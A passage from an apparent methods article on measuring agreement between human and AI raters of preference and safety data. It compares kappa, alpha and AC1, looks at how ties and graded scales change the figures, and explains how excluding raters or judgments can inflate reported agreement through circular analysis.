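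Some safety tests avoid the problem because violations are common in their samples. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether 90 model responses broke a given rule. They agreed on 88.9%, and kappa was 0.76, close to the 0.78 that 2p - 1 would give. Violations were much rarer in *CompOrca* (2026), where an AI judge went through a training dataset five times and flagged about 3% of the responses as noncompliant each time. Any two passes matched on about 98% of responses, for which 2p - 1 would give 0.96, but Fleiss's kappa was 0.677. The passes came from one AI model, but kappa is calculated the same way for people.

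There is a simple way to see where the lower figure comes from. Let q be the share of judgments that flag an item, and s the probability that a second judgment flags an item that the first one flagged. Two judgments on an item disagree with probability 2q(1 - s), and two random judgments disagree with probability 2q(1 - q), so

α = 1 - (1 - s) / (1 - q) = (s - q) / (1 - q).

When flags are rare, alpha is nearly equal to s. A kappa of 0.677 therefore means that if one pass flagged a response, another would flag it a little over two thirds of the time. The 98% consists almost entirely of responses that nobody would have flagged.

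Gwet's AC1 is a chance-corrected coefficient that stays high in such cases. Its premise is that raters guess only occasionally, on items they find hard, so most matches are not due to chance. The coefficient infers how much guessing went on from how evenly raters used the labels. With π_k for the share of judgments that gave label k, and K labels, chance agreement is

A_e = (1 / (K - 1)) × Σ π_k(1 - π_k).

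For two labels, chance agreement under AC1 is 2q(1 - q), where q is the share of ratings that use one of the labels. The same formula gives expected *disagreement* under alpha. When the labels are evenly split, chance agreement is 50% under both coefficients. When raters flag 5% of items, it is 90.5% under alpha and 9.5% under AC1. The table shows how this affects the two coefficients when raters agree on 90% of items.

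| Share of judgments that flag harm | Probability that a second rater confirms a flag | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 75% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0% | -0.05 | 0.89 |

Researchers disagree about which coefficient to use. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, used Gwet's AC1 for its physicians' ratings because of the "kappa paradox", in which raters agree on nearly everything and still get a low kappa. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early open model, also chose Gwet's coefficients because they were the most stable across its measurements. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) argue in *Rating Roulette* that this is not a paradox, because when one label dominates, even 90% agreement can be worse than chance, and a coefficient should show this.

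For harm ratings, Haldar and Hockenmaier have the stronger argument. In the bottom row of the table, AC1 is 0.89 even though the raters flagged no items in common. That figure would badly mislead anyone who wants to use the data to recognize harmful responses.

The complaint about instability is fair, though. In the earlier check of 200 test pairs, kappa was 0 because of a single pair that only one rater rejected. If the other rater had rejected it too, kappa would have been 1. AC1 is above 0.99 either way, but no coefficient can make up for so few rejections. The remedy is for raters to judge more items of the rare kind. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication*, did this when random sampling turned up few stigmatizing texts. The alpha for such an enriched sample no longer describes the original mix, so a developer should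 report the rare items' share of both the original data and the enriched sample.

AC1 values are also hard to compare across tasks, because chance agreement under AC1 cannot exceed 1/K, where K is the number of options. When Baes and colleagues asked whether a text was stigmatizing, exact agreement was 0.66 and AC1 was 0.40. When they asked about the kind of stigma, with three options, exact agreement was lower, at 0.61, but AC1 was higher, at 0.54.

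### Ties

If raters can call a comparison a tie, a developer may count ties as a third answer, split them between the two responses or drop them. The best-known example is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports about 3,000 votes on answers from six models, cast by 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first part of the questions, two people agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% of the time without them. Chance agreement is lower with three options, but correcting for this still leaves a gap, with S at 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without them.

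The published counts are 721 including ties and 479 excluding them. If these are counts of vote pairs, the two people chose the same winner in about 388 pairs and opposite winners in 91. Both called a tie in 66 pairs, and only one did in the remaining 176. The next table shows the results of applying five rules to these 721 pairs, assuming the first and second positions won equally often.

| Rule for ties | Percent agreement | Chance-corrected |
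|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third answer | 63% | 0.43 |
| A coin toss replaces each tie | 71% | 0.41 |
| A tie lies halfway between the responses, with squared differences | – | 0.52 |
| Pairs with any tie drop out | 81% | 0.62 |
| A tie agrees with every answer | 87% | 0.59 |

All five rules are defensible, but they measure different things. The last one, which Dsouza and Kovatchev call "soft" agreement, counts only outright contradictions as disagreement. Their raters had no preference in 20% of judgments, and soft agreement was 0.81, compared with 0.59 for strict agreement.

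The fourth rule is the most common in preference work and the easiest to misread. The "over 80%" in Zheng and colleagues' abstract is agreement without ties, which leaves out a third of the vote pairs. When *Learning to summarize from human feedback* measured how often raters agreed with researchers, it also excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Anthropic included a comparison in its dataset only if the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest option. Percentages from such projects are comparable to the 81%, not the 63%.

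The 81% agreement figure, which excludes every pair of votes with a tie, can be too high even for a developer who discards ties before training. Excluding those pairs requires two votes on each comparison, but most comparisons in a large dataset get only one, so the developer keeps every comparison where that one rater picked a winner. In the MT-Bench votes, when one rater picked a winner, a second would have picked the same winner about 68% of the time, the opposite one 16% of the time, and a tie 16% of the time.

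Haldar and Hockenmaier computed alpha from the released MT-Bench votes, using the 761 examples with at least two human ratings and ranking a tie between a vote for one response and a vote for the other. Human raters had an alpha of 0.478 and an "accuracy" of 0.827. They attribute the gap to chance, which explains only part of it. Accuracy is also higher because it measures agreement with the majority vote, which includes the rater's own vote. If three raters are unanimous on half the comparisons and split two to one on the rest, they match the majority 83% of the time on average but match each other only 67% of the time.

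Some recent papers report agreement both with and without ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of personalized emotional support, AI judges agreed with human experts 69% of the time with ties included and 77% with ties excluded.

### Direction and strength

Graded scales add another choice, because each rating combines two judgments: which response is better, and by how much. When alpha is calculated from squared differences, it depends mostly on the first. Suppose two raters use a scale with the values -3, -2, -1, 1, 2 and 3, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, and always prefer the same response but choose the strength at random. The average squared difference is 4/3 between their ratings of the same comparison and 28/3 between ratings drawn at random from all comparisons, so alpha is 1 - 1/7, or 0.86, even though the raters agree on strength only by chance.

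Alpha is 0.86 partly because the scale has no zero. The step from -1 to 1 is twice as long as the others, so its squared difference is four times as large. Renumbering the six options from 1 to 6 makes all steps equal and lowers alpha to 0.77. Neither coding is wrong, but a report should state which one it uses.

Alpha for preference strength can also be far above or below alpha for direction. If two groups of raters each agree on direction 73% of the time, alpha for direction is 0.46 in both groups.

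- In one group, strength is random and has nothing to do with whether the raters agree. Alpha on the six-point scale is 0.39.
- In the other, raters disagree about direction only on close calls, where one answers -1 and the other 1. On the remaining comparisons they choose between 2 and 3, or -2 and -3, at random. Alpha is 0.86.

Alpha can therefore be high on a graded scale even when raters often disagree about which response is better. Whether that is a problem depends on how the ratings are used in training. If the developer reduces them to a choice between two responses, the reward model learns only which response was preferred, so the relevant alpha is the one for direction, which is 0.46 in both groups.

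Published examples show effects of very different sizes. Dsouza and Kovatchev combined direction and strength on a scale from -2 to 2, which raised weighted kappa from 0.40 to 0.43. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa between an AI judge and people from 0.64 to 0.67. *RECITE* (2026), a study of AI systems that revise eligibility criteria, compared an AI judge with ten experts. Weighted kappa was 0.694 on a scale from 0 to 4, but kappa was 0.292 when the question was whether the answer was acceptable. The second figure has a standard deviation of 0.286, so the true gap could be much smaller.

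AC2, the version of AC1 for graded scales, again behaves differently when raters use only part of the scale. If two people each toss a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every item on a five-point scale, alpha is 0, but AC2 is 0.91 with Gwet's ordinal weights, which count adjacent scores as 90% agreement. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports AC2 values between 0.52 and 0.87 for people who rated chatbot sessions from 1 to 5, and interprets them as moderate to strong agreement. Readers can't judge that interpretation without knowing how the scores were spread.

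### Kappa between arbitrary raters

Cohen's kappa suits projects like *EUDAIMONIA*, in which one pair of raters rated all 30 responses in each group. In large crowdsourced projects, few pairs of raters share enough comparisons, so developers put one judgment of each comparison in a column called "rater 1" and another in a column called "rater 2", then compute weighted kappa between the columns. Each column then mixes the answers of many people.

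If the order of the judgments is random, both columns have the same mix of answers, so kappa is nearly identical to alpha. With quadratic weights, kappa is nearly identical to alpha with squared differences. Dsouza and Kovatchev assigned two of their 33 raters to each comparison, and their weighted kappa was 0.43 and their alpha 0.44.

In the earlier example of two raters with a kappa of 0.19 and an alpha of about zero, shuffling who counts as "rater 1" on each comparison also lowers kappa to about zero. The order must be random, because if a file lists the higher rating first, the columns differ for a reason unrelated to the raters and kappa is meaningless.

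### Cut-offs

Authors often interpret these coefficients with fixed thresholds. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) traces the two most common sets. In 1977 Landis and Koch labelled a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff, writing for researchers who classify texts and broadcasts, accepted data with an alpha of at least 0.800 as reliable and allowed tentative conclusions from 0.667. He later called 0.8 the absolute minimum and preferred 0.9. Klie and colleagues consider all these thresholds arbitrary and without theoretical foundation, but cite experienced researchers who find that the thresholds work well in practice.

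The thresholds are hard to reach for preferences. On a balanced two-way choice, an alpha of 0.667 requires 83% agreement and 0.800 requires 90%. All the projects in the first table fall well short of both. In the memory study, people matched their own earlier choices only 68% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier measure the MT-Bench voters against 0.8, but the voters' shortfall may reflect differences in taste as much as poor rating.

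Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparisons are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. That is an S of 0.30 to 0.70, or "fair" to "substantial" within one project. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. A developer could therefore pass an agreement threshold by comparing strong models with weak ones, although close comparisons are often the ones a good model can still learn from.

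How much agreement is enough also depends on how the labels are used. Suppose each comparison has a response that most people prefer, and every rater picks it with the same probability a. Two raters then agree with probability a² + (1 - a)², so alpha is (2a - 1)². An alpha of 0.46 means a single judgment matches the majority preference 84% of the time, and an alpha of 0.80 means it matches 95% of the time. A researcher who treats each label as a fact may need 95%. For a reward model, 84% may be enough, because it learns from thousands of comparisons and the errors partly cancel if they are independent.

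Klie and colleagues recommend comparing a coefficient with those from similar tasks, and James mentions a proposal to use replication as the benchmark. Either comparison is fair only if both projects used the same coefficient and the same rule for ties. For example, under the Landis and Koch labels, agreement in the MT-Bench votes is "moderate" with ties included and "substantial" with ties excluded.

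## Excluding raters, comparisons or single judgments: what each changes

Developers can also change an agreement figure through post-hoc exclusion, which means removing some judgments after raters have submitted them. It takes three forms.

- Rater exclusion drops everything that one person submitted. The figure then describes the people who remain.
- Comparison exclusion drops an item with all its judgments. The figure describes the whole group of raters, but only on the comparisons that remain.
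- Single-judgment exclusion drops some answers but keeps both the comparisons and the people who gave the answers. The figure describes a collection of answers, which need not match any group of people.

These overlap in practice. If only two people judged a comparison and the developer drops one of them, alpha loses that comparison too.

Some exclusions are compatible with Hayes and Krippendorff's conditions for generalizing from a sample. For example, a study can exclude raters who fail an attention check or prompts that aren't in English, because another team can apply the same criteria when it hires raters and collects prompts. Excluding raters who disagree with the others, or comparisons on which any rater dissents, doesn't meet the conditions, because another team can't identify those raters or comparisons before collecting judgments.

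### What the rule uses, and when the developer chose it

Each form of exclusion can depend on agreement or on something else.

| What the developer drops | Rules that use agreement | Rules that use something else |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | People who often contradict the majority | People who fail questions with known answers |
| Comparisons | Items with widely spread ratings | Items with an incomplete response |
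| Single judgments | All but the three closest of five | Answers that took under ten seconds |

*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of people's tastes in images and video, doesn't use agreement between raters to decide what to exclude. It dropped 16 of its 145 raters because they often answered too fast, gave nearly the same rating throughout, or contradicted themselves when they saw an item again. It also dropped 3,254 single responses that took less than 10 seconds for an image or 30 seconds for a video clip. Similarly, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) removed 19 of the 123 people who had rated the safety of chatbot conversations, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

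Many projects combine exclusions from both columns. Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback*, collected 1,149,144 ratings of generated pictures of people wearing clothes. They dropped raters who failed tasks with obvious answers, gave the same answer more than 80% of the time, or disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time, which left 480,412 ratings. They then dropped every 50-picture questionnaire with an alpha of 0.4 or less, which left 431,800 ratings, or 38% of the original total. Average alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550.

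Some of this rise probably comes from removing careless people, and some is arithmetic, since dropping the lowest values raises an average. Readers can't separate the two because the paper gives one total for all three rules about raters. It also reports that 94.5% of the retained questionnaires have an alpha above 0.4, although the rule should have removed all the others, so it is unclear at which stage the average was calculated.

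A developer who chooses an exclusion rule after seeing the results can try several cut-offs and report the one with the highest alpha, even if the rule concerns only completion time. Fixing the rule beforehand prevents this, but a rule based on agreement can still inflate alpha. For example, keeping only the closest three of five judgments will inflate alpha even if the answers are random.

One way to use agreement more safely is to select raters by their agreement on old data, then measure their agreement on new data. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) recruited 600 crowd workers who had agreed well with others in the team's past tasks, and asked them whether they would recommend particular arguments for a speech. Their average kappa on the new task was a disappointing 0.12, but it was not inflated by selecting raters for their agreement on that task. *Automatic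 Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), by contrast, dropped raters partly for having a low average kappa with the others, then reported an average kappa that excluded them.

### Dropping one of three raters

The six comparisons used earlier to calculate alpha show how much one person can matter.

| Rater dropped | Comparisons that still count | Matching pairs | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 9 of 14 | 0.286 |
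| Rater 1 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.125 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.125 |
| Rater 3 | 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.686 |

Without rater 3 there are 12 judgments, seven for A and five for B. The two remaining raters disagree only on comparison 4, so alpha is 1 - 11 × 1 / 35 = 0.686. Hayes and Krippendorff say a coefficient should not depend on which observers take part. Alpha's formula treats all raters alike, but its value stays stable only if the raters really are interchangeable.

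A developer who wants to report 0.686 needs a reason for dropping rater 3. Disagreement with the other raters is a weak one. The others were unanimous on all four comparisons that rater 3 judged, and rater 3 contradicted them on two. But if an ordinary rater matches a unanimous pair 73% of the time, about the rate of agreement between raters in the InstructGPT data, then about 30% of ordinary raters would contradict the pair on at least two of four comparisons. Dropping rater 3 for disagreeing is also circular, because alpha is supposed to measure this disagreement.

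Rater 3 also skipped comparisons 4 and 6, which might indicate a lack of effort. But the other two raters disagreed on comparison 4, so skipping it may have been sensible. Rater 3's answers were A, B, B and A, so this rater did not press the same button every time.

To have a better reason for excluding a rater, a developer needs information that isn't in the table of answers. Suppose comparison 2 asked for 17 × 24 and only response A gave 408. Rater 3's choice of B would then be an error regardless of what the other raters chose, although a developer should want more than one such error before excluding someone. Or suppose rater 3 spent five seconds on each pair of page-long responses, which is too little time for anyone to read them. The developer should then exclude rater 3 even if the answers had matched everyone else's.

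Alpha is 0.686 whatever the reason for the exclusion. If the reason is good, alpha very roughly estimates agreement between people who do the task properly. Otherwise, it describes only the agreement between raters 1 and 2.

In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) excluded an annotator who agreed well with another. Three student annotators helped develop instructions for finding enthymemes (arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion) in tweets. On the last set of 40 tweets, annotators 1 and 3 had a kappa of 0.746, while alpha for all three was 0.310, so annotator 2 must have agreed much less with the others. A rule based on agreement would probably have excluded annotator 2. Pastor and Oostdijk instead excluded annotator 1 before the main project, because that annotator's written explanations went off topic or ignored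 the instructions for several tweets in a row. They could see this only because they had asked for explanations as well as labels.

Excluding many raters at once can also raise agreement overall but lower it for some labels. In *What is the ground truth?*, Martín-Morató and Mesaros (2021) had 133 students mark which of ten sounds they heard in short recordings. They estimated each student's competence with MACE, a statistical model that infers the likely correct answers and each rater's reliability from how the raters agree. Keeping only the 64 most competent students raised alpha from 0.696 to 0.745, but alpha for footsteps fell from 0.271 to 0.236. Simulated students who answered at random got much lower competence scores than most of the real ones. Martín-Morató and Mesaros therefore suspected that the real students were mostly diligent but heard the recordings differently, in which case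 the exclusion removed many diligent students.

### Changing the team

In the main enthymeme project, different trios labeled different batches of about 185 tweets, with the same instructions. (Annotator 1 here is not the student above.)

| Annotators | Alpha in each batch | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.693, 0.753 | 85.7%, 91.0% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.324, 0.381, 0.544 | 74.8%, 72.8%, 80.5% |
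| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.218, 0.280 | 51.9%, 56.8% |

Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the range from 0.218 to 0.753 mainly to the composition of the teams, and say that the best and worst pairs of batches differ in nothing else. But each batch also contained different tweets, so these figures can't separate the effect of the team from that of the tweets. Stronger evidence that the team mattered comes from a separate set of 186 tweets that all five people labeled. On that set, kappa between pairs of annotators 1, 2 and 3 reached 0.803, while annotators 4 and 5 agreed less with the rest.

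The tweets seem to have mattered too, since alpha for annotators 2, 3 and 4 ranged from 0.324 to 0.544 across their batches. One of these batches had higher percent agreement than another (74.8% against 72.8%) but lower alpha (0.324 against 0.381). The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 63% in the first batch and 56% in the second, because one label dominated more in the first. The first trio's batches alone would suggest an alpha above 0.69 for this task, but alpha for all seven batches together is 0.453.

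*COBIAS* (Govil, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger change in agreement. The researchers took 3,614 statements containing stereotypes, had a language model insert blanks where context could go, and asked three people whether the blanks were suitable. Fleiss's kappa was -0.08. One of the three had said yes to 95.8% of the statements, and interviews showed that they all understood "context" differently. Two new annotators, both from human-computer interaction, then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71.

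The published counts suggest that alpha would still have been low without annotator 2. All three annotators said yes to 766 statements and no to 70. Two of the three said yes to another 1,525, and two said no to the remaining 1,253. Together with the 95.8%, these counts imply that annotators 1 and 3 agreed on 56% to 60% of the statements. Dropping annotator 2 would therefore have raised alpha only to between about 0.1 and 0.2.

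The 0.71 came from a different pair of raters, who judged only a sample of the statements. Govil and colleagues attribute it to the pair's shared background in computer science. That is plausible, but the design can't separate the effect of their background from the choice of statements, or from the chance that these two people happened to think alike.

The 0.71 figure also doesn't describe the labels in the final dataset. That dataset contains 2,291 statements, exactly the number that at least two of the original three annotators accepted (766 + 1,525). Annotator 2 accepted nearly everything, so a statement usually needed only one more yes. At least two annotators accepted 63% of the statements. If all three had answered at random, each saying yes as often as they actually did, at least two would have accepted 65% or more.

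### Dropping comparisons

Excluding comparisons can lower alpha as well as raise it. Suppose two raters judge whether 100 responses are safe or harmful. Both answer "safe" on 80 and "harmful" on 10, and they disagree on the other 10. The table shows how alpha changes when a developer removes different items.

| Items removed | Percent agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.256 | 0.61 |
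| The 10 that both called harmful | 88.9% | 0.106 | -0.05 |
| 10 that both called safe | 88.9% | 0.279 | 0.60 |
| 5 of the 10 splits | 94.7% | 0.230 | 0.77 |

Removing the 10 harmful items barely changes percent agreement, but alpha falls from 0.61 to below zero. Before the removal, 30 of the 200 judgments are "harmful", so two judgments drawn at random would differ 25.6% of the time, while the raters differ on only 10% of items. Afterwards, only 10 of the 180 judgments are "harmful", so two judgments drawn at random would differ 10.6% of the time, while the raters differ on 11.1% of items, slightly more than chance.

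The lower alpha is accurate for the remaining data. Every remaining "harmful" judgment is one the other rater rejected, so these data contain no evidence that the raters can agree on what is harmful. But the raters are no worse than before. A developer who withholds clearly harmful responses from a public release could unintentionally cause this drop, and should also report alpha for the full set.

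Rare labels can have a similar effect even when nothing is excluded. *PIVOTSBench* (2026) tests how well AI models understand relationships between people. Its annotators agreed exactly on 86.23% of the items for one aspect of a relationship, but alpha was only 0.6434 because the labels were so unbalanced.

For preference strength, obvious comparisons affect alpha the way the harmful items did above. Suppose that on half of the comparisons both raters answer 3, or both answer -3, because one response is plainly better. On the other half, each rater picks -1 or 1 at random. Alpha with squared differences is 0.90. Without any change in the raters' behavior, alpha falls to 0 if the developer removes the obvious comparisons, perhaps because a model has little to learn from them, and rises to 1 if the developer removes the close calls instead.

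Excluding items with low agreement usually removes the difficult ones. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a study of explanations for AI predictions, dropped explanations whose quality scores had a standard deviation above 1.25, because some had received scores as far apart as 1 and 5. The remaining 718 explanations suited the study, which needed reasonably consistent scores.

Agreement figures for only the items that most raters agreed on are hard to compare with figures for all items. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier study that kept only sentences on which a majority of crowd workers agreed, and then reported kappas of 0.48 to 0.86. Those kappas also compared the majority votes of groups, which vary less than individual answers. The 2026 study calculated alpha on all its texts and got 0.72 and 0.68 for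 its two hardest indicators. These values fall within the earlier range, but they measure agreement between individuals and include the difficult texts.

### Dropping single judgments

*HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, uses the same rule as HelpSteer3-Preference, keeping the three judgments closest together out of up to five on each item. An invented example with five raters shows the effect, with the judgments the developer keeps in bold.

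| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **A** | **A** | **A** | B | B |
| 2 | B | B | **A** | **A** | **A** |
| 3 | **B** | **B** | A | A | **B** |
| 4 | A | **B** | **B** | **B** | A |
| 5 | **A** | B | B | **A** | **A** |

The kept answers agree perfectly, so alpha is 1. With all 25 answers, percent agreement is 40% and alpha is -0.15. No two of these raters agreed on more than three of the five comparisons, and raters 1 and 3 agreed on only one. The reported agreement doesn't describe any fixed group of raters, because the kept answers came from a different three raters for each comparison.

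Retention rates can hide this. All five raters and all five comparisons remain in the data, so a report that gives only those two counts would suggest that the developer excluded nothing. The share of judgments left, 60%, shows how much was excluded.

Dropping single judgments for reasons other than disagreement is less of a problem. *XPASS-Vis* removed responses made in under ten seconds per image, without checking whether they matched anyone else's. Its agreement figure therefore describes responses that took at least ten seconds, and another team could apply the same minimum. The exclusion could still shift alpha if people answer quickly mainly when an item is easy.

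### Borderline cases

A rater who always picks the first response is not expressing a preference, and a developer can detect this from that rater's answers alone. If the responses are shuffled, a careful rater has only about a one in a thousand chance of picking the first in 30 or more of 40 comparisons. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) suggests another check for studies in which people state how likely they are to prefer one system's output to another's. The probabilities a person gives for the two orders should add up to 1, so it proposes excluding anyone whose total exceeds 1.1, a limit that someone who always favors the first output would go well over.

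The same habit is harder to recognize when some labels are naturally more common than others. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shoppers, excluded workers who overwhelmingly favored one of four options. The five workers it lists as examples chose their favorite option in 65% to 72% of their answers. Whether that is suspicious depends on how often other people chose the same option on the same questions.

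Agreement is a poor way to catch such raters. In the example with 100 responses, someone who answered "safe" every time would match each of the two raters 85% of the time, only slightly less often than they match each other (90%). In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) added simulated raters who always gave the most common answer to two real datasets, then removed the raters with the lowest average kappa. No matter how many raters they removed, this method never separated simulated raters from real ones more accurately than removing nobody.

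The opposite error is to exclude a careful rater with a minority view. Imagine ten people who compare short answers with detailed ones. Eight always prefer the detailed answer and two always prefer the short one. Pairs of raters agree 64% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.29 if the answers' positions are shuffled. Excluding the two raises agreement to 100% and alpha to 1. The two read everything and were perfectly consistent, so they would pass any fair attention check. The higher figures are correct for people who prefer detailed answers, but ten new raters from the same population would probably include about two who prefer short ones, so the figures overstate how much the new raters would agree.

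Manual checks can lead to this mistake too. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of people's reactions to AI-generated images, used attention checks and working times to flag raters, then inspected their answers. One sign of low effort was a pattern of giving the same answer for how harmful an image was to the rater and to others. Some people who answer this way are rushing, but others may think the image is equally harmful to everyone, so the short working times were useful as separate evidence.

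Raters sometimes disagree because the prompt is ambiguous. If a user asks for the rules of football, and one response explains soccer and the other American football, careful raters in London and Chicago may well choose differently. Neither should be excluded for this, but a rule that excludes raters based on how often they disagree with others would penalize those who happened to receive many such prompts. Dropping the comparison is reasonable if the developer wants data only on clear requests.

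The developer shouldn't use the votes to decide which prompts are ambiguous, though. Three raters from Chicago would probably agree on the football question, and the prompt would stay in the data even though it was just as ambiguous. Someone who hasn't seen the votes should read the prompts and mark the unclear ones, and the developer should drop all of those, including the ones on which everyone agreed.

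## Why keeping the agreeing judgments raises agreement even in random data

Keeping only the judgments that agree most raises reported agreement even if the raters never read the responses. Suppose three people flip coins to choose between response A and response B. At least two of their answers always match, so a developer who keeps the two closest judgments on each comparison always gets perfect agreement. About half of the kept pairs are A-A and half are B-B, so two judgments drawn at random from all the kept data differ about half the time. Expected disagreement is therefore about 0.5, while observed disagreement is 0, so alpha is 1.

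The table shows what several rules do to coin flips when there are many comparisons.

| Rule | Comparisons left | Judgments left | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Keep the closest two of three | 100% | 67% | 1 |
| Keep the closest three of four | 100% | 75% | 0.5 |
| Keep the closest three of five | 100% | 60% | 1 |
| Three raters, drop every split comparison | 25% | 25% | 1 |
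| Five raters, drop every split comparison | 6% | 6% | 1 |

A developer who drops every split comparison loses most of the data, which a reader would notice. Keeping the closest three of five judgments removes no comparisons, because five answers to a two-way question always include at least three that match. Four raters answering by coin flip split evenly in six of the 16 possible outcomes, and the closest three judgments then include a mismatch.

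### How the selection raises the figure

The argument has four steps.

1. Every judgment is partly chance. The same rater might have answered differently on another day, as participants in the memory study did for 32% of their choices, and a different rater might have received the comparison.
2. Whether two judgments match is therefore also partly chance.
3. The rule keeps judgments that match and drops those that don't, whatever the reason for the match. The kept judgments therefore include a larger share of lucky matches than the full set did.
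4. The developer calculates agreement from those same judgments, so the luck counts as agreement.

Some of the reported agreement comes from this luck, so new judgments on the same comparisons would agree less often.

The argument depends on all four steps. If chance played no part in the judgments, the rule would have no lucky matches to select. If the rule used something unrelated to agreement, such as a minimum working time, it would drop chance matches and chance mismatches alike. And if the developer measured agreement on held-out judgments, which played no part in the selection, the luck in the selected judgments would not affect the result.

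*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes this kind of distortion from the selective reporting of accurate results. The earlier example of excluding two people who prefer short answers is selective reporting, because the eight who remain would reach an alpha of 1 again on new comparisons. The coin flippers would not reach it again, so their alpha of 1 isn't accurate for any group of people.

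Developers often describe the judgments they drop as outliers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) kept the three most similar judgments on each comparison in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA dataset, "to avoid interference by outliers". That aim is sensible if one rater misread the prompt, but the same rule excludes two of every five judgments as outliers even when all five are coin flips and none is worse than the others. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for scientists, lists removing "outliers" as a form of circular analysis when researchers choose the criterion afterwards and it is relevant to the outcome.

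### The same error in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued at length about this error in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers usually analyze only some of them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the term "circular analysis", or "double dipping", for using the same data both to select voxels and to measure the effect in them.

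They demonstrated it with recordings from people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the recordings to select voxels that responded differently under different conditions. Then they split the recordings in half and used the patterns in one half to identify the conditions in the other. They identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Randomly generated numbers produced equivalent results. Splitting the recordings after selecting the voxels didn't provide a proper test, because the selection had already favored voxels that happened to behave consistently across both halves.

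Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed the problem because studies were reporting implausibly high correlations, above 0.8, between brain activity and personality. Random error in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI, the limit is the square root of 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.74. Of the 53 researchers who replied to their survey, 28 had selected voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

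In preference data, how consistently raters repeat their own judgments limits how often they can be expected to agree with each other. A published agreement rate well above that limit suggests that something other than the raters' judgment raised it, and keeping only the agreeing judgments is an obvious possible cause.

To show the error outside brain imaging, Vul and colleagues compared ten days of temperature readings from a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange. They averaged only the strongest correlations and got -0.87. Lazar (2009) commented that the error is a type of selection bias and is neither new nor specific to fMRI. Statisticians study it under the name "inference after selection".

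### Random ratings on a graded scale

Coin flips are the extreme case, since judgments on a two-way choice either match completely or not at all. On a graded scale, the closest judgments can still differ, so alpha stays below 1. The rule used in both *HelpSteer2-Preference* and *HelpSteer3-Preference* is useful to try on random ratings. On a scale from -3 to 3 without a zero, it keeps the closest three judgments and drops the comparison if their spread (the highest minus the lowest) is more than two.

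Suppose three raters each pick one of the six values at random. There are 6³ = 216 equally likely outcomes.

| Spread of the three ratings | Outcomes | Average squared difference between two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.40 |
| 3 or more | 156 | dropped |

A spread of 0 means all three raters chose the same value, which can happen in six ways. For a spread of 1, the ratings must use both values of a neighboring pair. There are four such pairs (-3 and -2, -2 and -1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3), and three raters can use both values of a pair in 2³ - 2 = 6 ways, for a total of 24. For a spread of 2, the ratings can run from -3 to -1 or from 1 to 3, each in 12 ways. They can also run from -1 to 1, but only in six ways because the scale has no zero.

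The rule therefore keeps 60 of the 216 outcomes, or 28%. Observed disagreement among them is (24 × 0.67 + 30 × 2.40) / 60 = 1.467.

Expected disagreement depends on which values remain. The 60 outcomes contain 180 ratings: 27 each of -3, -2, 2 and 3, and 36 each of -1 and 1. Their average is zero, so the expected squared difference between two ratings drawn at random is twice the average square, 2 × 4.3 = 8.6. This gives

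α = 1 - 1.467 / 8.6 = 0.83.

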